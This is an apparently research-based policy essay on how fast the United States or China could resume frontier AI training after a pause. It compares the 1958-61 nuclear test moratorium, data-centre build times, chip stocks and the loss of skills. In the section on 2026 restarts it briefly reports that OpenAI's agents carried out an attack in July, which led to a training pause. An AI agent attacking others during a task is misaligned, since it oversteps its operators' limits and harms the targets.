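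The most detailed account of what followed is Ogle's (1985) *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, which draws on more than 70 interviews and his own work as a leader of the American test programme. After his death, four colleagues finished the book for the Department of Energy. They added an epilogue that argues for continued testing, so their conclusions need more caution than the dates and equipment lists.

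#### What the Americans let lapse

American officials came to believe that any future tests would take place underground or in deep space, and they wound down the Pacific site where the country had tested its largest weapons in the atmosphere. The Army had 1,000 people at Eniwetok atoll at the end of 1958, fewer than 400 by the end of July 1959 and 20 by that December. Ogle calls the result "an almost useless piece of real estate". The joint task force that had run the Pacific tests dissolved on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

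The Nevada test site did better. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme, tried to keep it ready to resume full-scale testing within 90 days. According to *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the Energy Department's history of the site (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), crews stayed at work on nuclear rocket and ramjet engines, plans for peaceful nuclear explosions, and preparations for research into detecting underground tests. Los Alamos, one of the two main weapons laboratories, also ran 35 "hydronuclear" experiments on the safety of existing weapons. Most of these released less energy than a thousandth of a pound of high explosive, and Eisenhower ruled that they weren't weapons tests.

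The epilogue to Ogle's book calls the survival of this workforce "fortuitous", because contingency planning had little to do with it. According to the epilogue, the United States was better placed to resume underground testing in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier. Readiness had slumped at the start of the pause and then partly recovered.

Los Alamos lacked places to test its bombs. In May 1961 its director, Norris Bradbury, said he had five devices ready and could fire them about two weeks apart if he had suitable holes and cable. The laboratory had been asking for deep vertical holes since 1959, but the commission had spent most of its construction money on tunnels.

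By 1961, secrecy was also delaying the work. General Austin Betts, who ran the commission's military programme, warned that news of preparations might suggest that the United States was negotiating in bad faith at Geneva. In July he told Livermore, the other main laboratory, that his orders were to do nothing the press could pick up, and he saw no way to drill without attracting attention. Norman Ramsey, a physicist advising the commission, thought visible digging wouldn't harm the talks. But at the end of August the commission still hadn't authorised any vertical holes and was still planning its cable order.

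American preparations weren't entirely open either. The commission's Nevada office charged some of the tunnel work to the research programme on detecting underground tests. When the Soviet government announced its own return to testing, it said it was an open secret that the United States was about to begin underground tests and was waiting for a pretext. This was propaganda, but it had some basis, and it shows a difficulty with Schell's plan, since a rival may be unable to tell whether a state preparing to restart would do so only in response.

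#### Two restarts

The Soviet Union hid its preparations to resume nuclear testing. In late July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told the American disarmament adviser John McCloy that his scientists were pressing him to test and wanted to try a 100-megaton bomb, but that he had held them off so far. On 28 August, Soviet broadcasts warned aircraft to avoid part of Siberia. The government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it carried out the first test two days later.

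The pace that followed would have been very hard to improvise. Fehner and Gosling count 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, while the foreword to Ogle's book gives 45 in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. Their combined yield exceeded that of all earlier test series by all countries. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, whom Ogle quotes, thought the preparations had obviously continued in secret throughout the Geneva talks.

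The Americans detected the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 at once, but they had missed the preparations. Tests were easier to detect than violations of the later INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. Washington and Moscow argued for years over whether that treaty had been violated.

On 3 September, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister offered to ban atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and 5th, and on the 5th Kennedy announced that the United States would resume testing underground. On 15 September, the United States fired a 2.6-kiloton device called Antler in a Nevada tunnel. The response took 16 days from the Soviet announcement, including six to decide.

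The restart delay, which runs until work is back at its former pace, was much longer than those ten days. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had asked what the commission could fire within two, four and six weeks. Its managers answered that they could fire a few improvised small shots, but that these would use up scarce cable and delay the rest of the programme. Betts had already warned in August that only about four of the first tests could go ahead with reasonable assurance of useful measurements. The hurry also led to radioactive leaks. Kennedy had promised tests "with no fallout", but a cloud of radioactive gas from Antler drifted beyond the site boundary, and the next several Nevada shots leaked as well. Even so, the programme had carried out 44 tests in Nevada by the end of June 1962, almost all of them underground.

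Atmospheric testing took much longer to resume. On 4 September 1961 the commission's general manager estimated that large devices, which had to be tested overseas, would need at least three months' preparation. Kennedy approved a Pacific series, Operation Dominic, in March 1962, and it began in April, more than seven months after the first Soviet shot. Most of the tests took place near Christmas Island, a British possession, partly because of concern about international opinion over the Marshall Islands, where Eniwetok lies.

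Some of the resumed tests went badly. In June 1962, controllers lost track of the missile carrying the first high-altitude warhead and destroyed the warhead in flight. The next missile broke up after 59 seconds and dropped debris on the island it was launched from. The Air Force had few suitable rockets to spare, and one of its depots reported that it had "literally scraped the bottom of the barrel" to find four.

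Ogle thought the Americans would have used Eniwetok if they had maintained the atoll, but he wasn't sure they would have tested any sooner or learned any more. Even before the moratorium, planning and training for the aircraft crews who sampled radioactive clouds normally began six months to a year before an operation. Kennedy also didn't give final approval until the seventh month. Part of the seven-month delay was therefore political, and part was the time normally needed to prepare a Pacific test series, so it is uncertain how much the pause itself added.

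### Whether the delay changed the balance

The Soviet Union gained a large lead in the number and size of its tests during the autumn of 1961, but it doesn't seem to have gained a decisive military advantage. The United States had a much larger nuclear arsenal when the moratorium began and still did when it ended. Tests could improve those weapons or reveal faults in them, but pausing tests didn't reduce the number of weapons.

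American experts had expected this. In July 1961, Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark saw no strong military urgency to test. They thought new tests might double the explosive power per pound of large weapons and make small ones somewhat more efficient. A scientific panel that reported to Kennedy in August found no urgent technical need to resume, though its draft report said it would be unwise to continue the moratorium indefinitely. Kennedy gave a political explanation on the day he announced the underground tests: "What choice did we have? They had spit in our eye three times."

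The delay may have mattered more in one narrower field, the effects of high-altitude nuclear explosions on radar, missiles and defensive warheads. The military wanted to understand these effects but could learn little about them from underground tests. Bradbury and Mark hadn't thought the question pressing because the other side was equally ignorant, but that reasoning held only while neither side tested. Bradbury, who sat on the scientific panel, warned Kennedy that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while the Americans tested only underground, which is roughly what happened until April 1962. If the head start brought any lasting advantage, it was probably in this field.

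The moratorium is good evidence that two states can resume at very different speeds after the same pause, especially when one has prepared in secret and the other is afraid to be seen preparing. But it is weak evidence about whether a seven-month lead is dangerous, because both sides already had plenty of weapons in 1961. Schelling feared a race between states that had none, in which the first few weapons might be decisive.

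A state that paused frontier AI development would keep its existing models, as the Americans kept their bombs, and could go on using them. If those models were good enough to deny a rival any decisive advantage, a slow restart would be embarrassing and expensive but not disastrous. But if the advantage came from having the newest models, and above all from using them to build the next generation, the old models would offer less protection than the American stockpile did.

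### The safeguards of 1963 and their decay

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in July 1963 to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. American military leaders remembered the scramble of the previous two years. During the Senate hearings on the treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on four safeguards, which the Kennedy administration promised to provide: strong weapons laboratories, a vigorous underground test programme, the ability to monitor other countries' tests, and readiness to resume atmospheric and other banned tests promptly.

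To support the promise of readiness, known as Safeguard C, the Air Force at first supplied several NC-135 aircraft as flying laboratories, B-52 bombers modified to drop test devices, and a fleet of planes to sample radioactive clouds. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico kept its crews in training and occasionally held realistic exercises with laboratory staff, many of whom had taken part in the Dominic tests.

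All this tied up aircraft, bases and skilled people for a return to testing that looked less likely every year. Even minimal upkeep could be expensive. In mid-1959 the commission expected to spend $8 million or $9 million in a single budget year maintaining a nearly idle Eniwetok. Safeguard C had to compete for money with active programmes, and eventually even Senator Henry Jackson, one of its firmest supporters, turned to more pressing matters.

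Safeguard C effectively ended in 1975, 12 years after the treaty. The Air Force withdrew its support, and President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the commitment. Other agencies took over much of the land, and equipment became obsolete or was neglected. By 1985, according to the epilogue to Ogle's book, the military had no expertise left in running atmospheric tests. The epilogue's writers wanted more testing and had reason to stress the loss, but the units were disbanded and the land was transferred regardless of their views.

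Underground testing lasted much longer because the treaty allowed it and the laboratories had a use for it. They carried out 713 tests in Nevada between August 1963 and September 1992. This regular work preserved their ability to test underground, but they lost the ability to test in the atmosphere, which they had only rehearsed. The foreword to Ogle's book estimates that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of what the country would have needed to resume atmospheric testing.

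When President Jimmy Carter sought a complete test ban in the late 1970s, his officials argued at length over how to avoid a repeat of 1961. In 1978 Carter decided that any ban must be temporary and must allow very small nuclear experiments in Nevada, partly to keep the people there ready to resume full-scale tests. A limit on AI development could similarly allow smaller training runs, which would keep engineers in practice. But if the American experience is a guide, these runs wouldn't by themselves keep the largest training clusters in working order.

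## How fast idle chips and data centres could return to frontier training

During a pause in frontier training, most chips would probably go on working for customers unless an agreement required the country to store or destroy them. How quickly they could return to training would depend on what they were doing when the pause ended. Chips that were answering users' questions would already have power, cooling and a network connection, all of which chips in a warehouse would need. A country that had kept only its chip factories would have to make new chips and build data centres to house them.

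| Capacity | Steps back to training | Slowest step | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | Move or cut off users; load software, data and a saved model; test the cluster | Freeing enough chips in one place | Days to a few weeks |
| Powered but idle chips | Test and repair; load software, data and a saved model | Finding and replacing faulty parts | Days to a few weeks |
| Stored chips, with a powered building ready | Deliver, install in racks, connect, test | Installation | A few weeks to three months |
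| Powered buildings without chips | Buy or make chips, then install them | Getting the chips | Six to nine months |
| Factories alone | Make chips, build a site and its power supply, install | Building the site | One to three years |

The first two estimates are judgements, because public measurements of such a switch are lacking. The others rest mainly on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the construction of AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company documents.

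### Chips that already have power

Returning an inference cluster to training requires no construction. Freeing enough chips in one place is likely to be the hard part, since a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them on a fast network. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can divide a data centre among users or run many jobs in it at once, so its total capacity may not be available for a single run.

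A rental deal in 2026 suggests that even very large clusters can change hands quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by 20 May Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. Anthropic was due to start using Colossus 2 in June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Both data centres belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that first shipped in 2022. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one H100-equivalent is any hardware with the peak speed of one H100.

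The deal is only weak evidence of how quickly training could restart, because the public dates don't show how long the technical handover took, or whether Anthropic has trained models there or only run them. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, so a government that wanted such a cluster back quickly might have to compensate the tenant on a similar scale or use emergency powers.

Chips that are switched on but idle can return to training without displacing customers. They rank second in the table only because faults can go unnoticed in unused machines. With regular tests, they could be the most ready of all. Epoch AI estimates that, in normal operation, large AI data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. This unused capacity is scattered across many sites and hours, so a planner can't treat it as a spare cluster.

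### Stored chips and empty buildings

The best public figures for installation time come from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported taking about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave installs chips all the time, so a country whose technicians had installed nothing for two years would probably be slower at first.

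These times also assume that the building is ready. For a new building, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operations, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then, it assumes a later start. Stored chips are therefore a much better reserve if somebody has also kept an empty, powered hall for them.

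A state could instead keep a powered hall without chips, which is cheaper but takes longer to bring back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, so an empty building ties up about a third of the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, but that estimate is for orders between $30 million and $1 billion. Filling a gigawatt site would take an order some 30 times the top of that range, so six months is plausible only if factories are already making AI chips in large numbers and the government can move to the front of the queue.

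If factories have to start a new batch of chips, manufacturing alone takes several months. Epoch AI allows five months from starting work on a silicon wafer to finishing a chip in its model of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. A significant upgrade to what a factory can make takes about two years.

### Building a new site

In November 2025, the data centres that Epoch AI tracked were taking, or expected to take, between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

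Colossus 2 narrowly missed that schedule. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building on 28 February 2025. The first chips were running by 19 October, less than eight months later, with 239 megawatts of power for computing equipment. This rose to 490 megawatts by 6 April 2026 and 946 by 15 June. Cooling and other overheads add 20–40%, so the site's total power passed a gigawatt between those last two dates, 13 to 15.5 months after work started. By mid-June the site had cost about $36 billion. A determined builder can therefore work much faster than Epoch AI's lead times, which are two to three years for projects of $10 billion to $30 billion.

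xAI moved quickly partly because it supplied its own power. It installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Many other new American sites rely on gas, since developers can build gas plants fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Smaller sites can be built faster. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months. That site must have been well under a gigawatt, since even the fastest plan for a gigawatt site took a year.

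Finke uses the four months to decide how much notice a state should have to give before it leaves an agreement. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. If a member gives notice that day, it can train again by the time the outsider's data centre opens. The outsider still has to train its model, which gives the member some extra time. But an outsider that already had a powered building could install its chips in three months or less and would be training before the notice period ended.

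### How long the training takes

Once a cluster is running, the length of a training run depends on how much arithmetic the run needs and how fast the cluster does it:

training time = total operations / (chips × speed × utilisation).

Speed is the peak number of operations a chip can do each second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves during the run. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

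A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is roughly the peak speed of an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. The cluster would do 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and finish the run in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds.

A million such chips would take 14.5 days if utilisation stayed the same, but it would probably fall, because communication takes up more time as a cluster grows. At 20% utilisation, the run would take 29 days. Few sites could attempt it. In late November 2026, only two on Epoch AI's list had more computing power than a million H100s: Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.475 million, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.019 million.

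A training run adds to recovery time but not to the restart delay. If a state could restart in two weeks and then needed 145 days to train its next model, its rival would have more than five months before that model existed, and longer if the developers first had to repeat experiments or prepare data. A run interrupted by the pause could finish sooner, since engineers can resume from its last saved state.

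The 5 × 10²⁶ figure is only an example. Developers of closed models no longer disclose how much compute they use, and no public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. In May, Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on such models after early 2025. Before then, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Training time rises in proportion to the number of operations, so a run ten times larger than the example would take four years on 100,000 chips, or 145 days on a million.

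### Why a stockpile ages

Chips in constant use break down, and so do the switches and optical links that connect them. Stored chips wear less, but some faults won't be discovered until the chips are powered on, and spare parts get harder to find as manufacturers move to newer designs. But failures are probably the smallest problem. If a hypothetical 5% of a stored cluster failed each year, about 90% of it would still work after two years.

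Newer chips would do more to reduce an idle data centre's value. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. If the claim holds, a data centre that kept its Blackwell chips through a pause would do less than a fifth of the work of a rival's Rubin data centre using the same amount of power. Refitting the old site would mean waiting for new chips, just as equipping an empty one would.

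The rival's total may also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a country with half the world's stock froze it while everyone else's tripled each year, its share would fall to a quarter after one year and a tenth after two. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that held the record at the start of a two-year pause would end it with about a tenth of the new record-holder's power.

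A state can avoid most of this decline if it stops training but keeps buying chips and building data centres. The five largest sites planned in the United States should have about 9 gigawatts of computing power in total when they are completed in 2027 and 2028. If the United States paused training but kept building, it would end the pause with far more capacity than it had at the start, though the response window would shrink on both sides if its rival also kept building.

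### American and Chinese compute

The United States has far more AI compute than China and makes far more of it, but China has more electricity.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) |
| Electricity generated in 2025, in trillion kilowatt-hours | About 4.4 | 10.6 |

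The first row comes from customs records and production data summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and includes the chips China makes itself. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If the same shares applied to that total, the United States had about 14 million and China about two million.

China's total is much less certain than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. That total excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates about 2.8 million, but its author expects that figure to be right only to within a factor of ten.

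A companion article in ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do, but this confirmation is weaker than it looks because it depends on an assumed share of chips in use. The author estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are running at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. The article's range for that percentage is 10% to 30%, so the total could be anything from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

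#### Chips and memory

Huawei's chips provide little total computing power, partly because they are slow. Its strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei also makes fewer chips, about 1.5 million in 2026 compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million.

The most immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With Chinese memory alone,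 Huawei might make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

At a million H100-equivalents a year, China would need 12 years to go from two million to 14 million and match a frozen American stock. But this assumes that Chinese memory production stays small. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China expands memory production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly as many as the United States had in total at the end of 2025.

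American chip production is vulnerable too. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Epoch AI finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Still, a crisis over Taiwan could cut off new American chips just when Washington wanted to resume frontier training, so chips already installed at home are a better reserve than chips on order from TSMC.

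#### How much protection a compute lead gives

A large lead in total compute doesn't prevent a rival from training a frontier model. China needs only a small part of its chips for one big run. ChinaTalk's demand-side article puts the country's dedicated training capacity at about 128,000 H100-equivalents. If these formed one cluster, they could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run from the example in 113 days at 40% utilisation. The American lead allows more experiments, more simultaneous runs and more users, all of which help developers improve their models, but a determined follower may not need years to match one particular model.

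That 113-day figure is optimistic for China, because its largest projects are small by American standards and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and would take 179 days to complete the same run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

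#### Electricity

China's advantage is its electricity supply. It generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. The article also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years, and the United States imports many of its transformers, including some from China.

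These totals don't measure spare power, since homes and factories use most of what a country generates. But they suggest that China could power a new data centre more easily than it could fill one with chips. Cheap power can also make up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt used for computing and Colossus 2 gets about 1,180, so a Chinese site like Horinger would need about 2.5 times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing speed. China adds hundreds of gigawatts a year, so it can supply the extra electricity.

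The United States, by contrast, might wait years to regain its data centres' grid connections if it paused and let them go to other users. A company can avoid that wait by generating its own electricity with turbines, as at Colossus 2, if it can obtain the turbines and the permits.

### Inference fleets as a reserve

A pause on training would leave frontier developers' large chip fleets running. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. If OpenAI moved half its fleet to training and could link the chips well enough, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 17 days at 40% utilisation.

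There was even more capacity outside these companies. The five developers with the most compute, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest ran other companies' cloud services or the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media. Five American companies own over 70% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so the American government would have few owners to deal with if it wanted to speed up a restart. But the frontier developers are growing faster than the industry as a whole, so this outside reserve may largely disappear within a few years.

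Using the reserve would hurt customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, mostly from people and companies who now use its models at work. The longer a pause lasts, the more these customers will depend on the chips that a restart would need. A state could limit the damage by securing the right to take back particular clusters, for instance through rental contracts, so that customers knew in advance which services might stop.

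Some inference chips would be of little use for training. Half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 are 950PRs, which it designed for the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the user's text. Huawei gave them a slower kind of memory to save scarce high-bandwidth memory. They would probably be poor training chips, so counting China's inference chips may overstate how much training capacity they could provide. American companies also use a mixture of hardware, but most of their Nvidia chips can handle both training and inference.

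A state that keeps chips running for inference can restart frontier training sooner, even when restarting violates an agreement. If an agreement stops training but lets both sides serve customers, each side can see that the other has enough running chips to begin a frontier run within weeks. The United States has the larger inference fleet, so it could move more chips to training. But if China needs only one successful run to gain a decisive advantage, having fewer chips in total may not slow it enough.

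### Letting chips serve users but not train

Some researchers want chips that can serve users but can't train new models, or are at least much worse at it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects several proposals for building such limits into hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new licence. It might run only approved models, or exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. The paper, which has a contributor who works for the campaign group PauseAI, acknowledges that some of these mechanisms aren't ready for use, particularly those that change the hardware.

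Governments might want limits they can add to existing data centres much sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay based on about a week of research, concludes that current prototypes would hardly slow training. It estimates that stricter measures "could probably buy at least 1 year" if governments put them in place early enough. Preparing them might take about a year. The essay first leaves open whether this could work at short notice, but a later note is more optimistic.

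The one-year estimate doesn't cover the case where AI systems are already doing research quickly when an agreement starts, and the essay doesn't predict how long the limits would hold then. If Amodei is right that such research has begun, this may well be the case that matters. The estimate is also one person's judgement about technology that nobody has tested at scale, so a planner should give it much less weight than the data-centre construction times.

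A year's delay would apply to a violator that tried to train with the limits still in place. A government that openly left the agreement could remove the limiting equipment from its own buildings, and removal would be the first step of its breakout. The restrained state would have to do the same before it could resume training. Limits therefore do little to delay an open breakout unless they are slow to remove, in which case they also delay the complying state's restart.

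### The restarts of 2026

Two companies paused part of their training in the summer of 2026 and later resumed it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks, on its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed the attack its agents had carried out in July and covered the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning.

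These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop important training for weeks and start again without losing its place. They don't show how long a restart takes, because the public dates cover only when work stopped and resumed, not how long engineers needed to return to full speed. The pauses lasted as long as they did because the companies were waiting for better safeguards, not because of equipment problems. When OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported.

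A national pause would be harder to end than the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies kept their staff and stored their models, and their clusters remained installed, powered and connected. Much of their other work continued, so engineers kept using the machines they would need for the restart. The pauses were too short for the chips to age. Each company could also decide when to resume without having to persuade a government or another country that resuming was legitimate.

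Under those conditions, a restart within days or a few weeks is plausible, so the table gives that range for chips that already have power. After a year or two, paying customers might be using all the capacity in the same data centres, the chips might be older than a rival's, and fewer people might have experience running a cluster of that size.

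## What happens to researchers, methods and stored models during a pause

A country could keep all its chips running through a pause and still struggle to train its next frontier model, because the people who knew how might have left or be out of practice. Some of their knowledge is in code, papers and logs of past training runs, which a company can store as easily as a finished model, but the rest is skill, which is harder to keep.

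### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but haven't written down, and perhaps can't. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions. They define explicit knowledge as information "that can be formulated in words or symbols", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

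*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted to build it again would have to reinvent part of it.

A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, describes interviews with American weapons designers. By the late 1980s the laboratories simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but designers still said that the programs left out major pieces of physics and that it took judgement to know which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and given up. A newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The country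 had about fifty good designers.

The two researchers also looked at countries that tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its near-copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its bomb took five years. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

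These durations include more than the time needed to relearn a skill. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The designers' testimony may also be biased, since some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. And a country can now buy computers and machines that do much of what early bomb-makers did by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that somebody prepared to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Their study is good evidence that records alone aren't enough, but it doesn't show how many months it would take to recover a lost skill.

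*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament permanent. A government that wants to be able to end an AI pause would try to preserve its own tacit knowledge, although it might be glad to see its rival's fade.

### What it cost to remake Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn one such process. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the production buildings closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

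NNSA expected difficulties, so it planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years for practice, and to run a small surviving pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered a substitute material but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against this assumption. NNSA then stopped funding the pilot plant for a time, and the new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. An urgent effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

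The trouble cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on stand-by for a year. The stand-by spending included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal that explains the trouble with remaking Fogbank. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. But the warhead needed the old impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, even excellent records would have left it out.

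The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which NNSA says it never lost the recipe, though retirements made it harder to rebuild production. The Center thought that bad planning and management did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained people. GAO's dates support this, because the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. NNSA needed two years of practice, probably because it had lost skill, but had only one because of bad management.

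Weapons laboratories have tried to save such knowledge. In 1995, scientists at Los Alamos and elsewhere were writing down what they knew for an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project (Los Angeles Times, 1995). But experience is still lost when people leave. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (Fialka) describes the retirement of John Richter, a designer who could claim 42 warheads that had been built and tested, compared with 45 for China's entire programme at the time.

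### What an AI team could forget

Training a frontier model takes similar judgement. Engineers have to choose the mixture of data and guess whether a technique that worked in a small experiment will still work in a run a thousand times larger. When the model's error suddenly jumps, they have to decide whether to wait or go back to the last saved state, and a wrong guess can waste weeks on a very expensive cluster. People learn these things mainly by working on large runs, and few have worked on many.

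AI skills should still be easier to keep than bomb-making skills. An engineer can test an idea on a small model within hours, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. A training run also leaves code, settings and measurements that describe the process much more completely than the notes from a chemical plant. Fogbank's makers had been idle for about a decade, far longer than the year or two that most advocates of slower AI development have in mind. A team that stayed together through a one-year pause would probably be out of practice for only a few weeks.

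Permitted work would keep some of the skills in use. Engineers who serve existing models to customers would still run large clusters, find faulty chips and write fast software. Safety researchers would still study the inner workings of models, test them and retrain them to change their behaviour, and the retraining would keep these researchers in practice at the later stages of training. Neither group would practise pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a new model learns from an enormous body of text on tens of thousands of chips. Underground tests after 1963 likewise kept American weapons laboratories good at underground testing but not at testing in the atmosphere.

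The smaller training runs still permitted during a pause would keep researchers practised in nearly every pretraining skill except judging what changes at the largest scale. That skill would fade first, and the state would need it most when it resumed frontier training.

### Where the researchers would go

AI researchers change employers often, even when business is good. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led Google's protein-folding project AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Southern 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his own start-up less than two years earlier, according to a June 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng.

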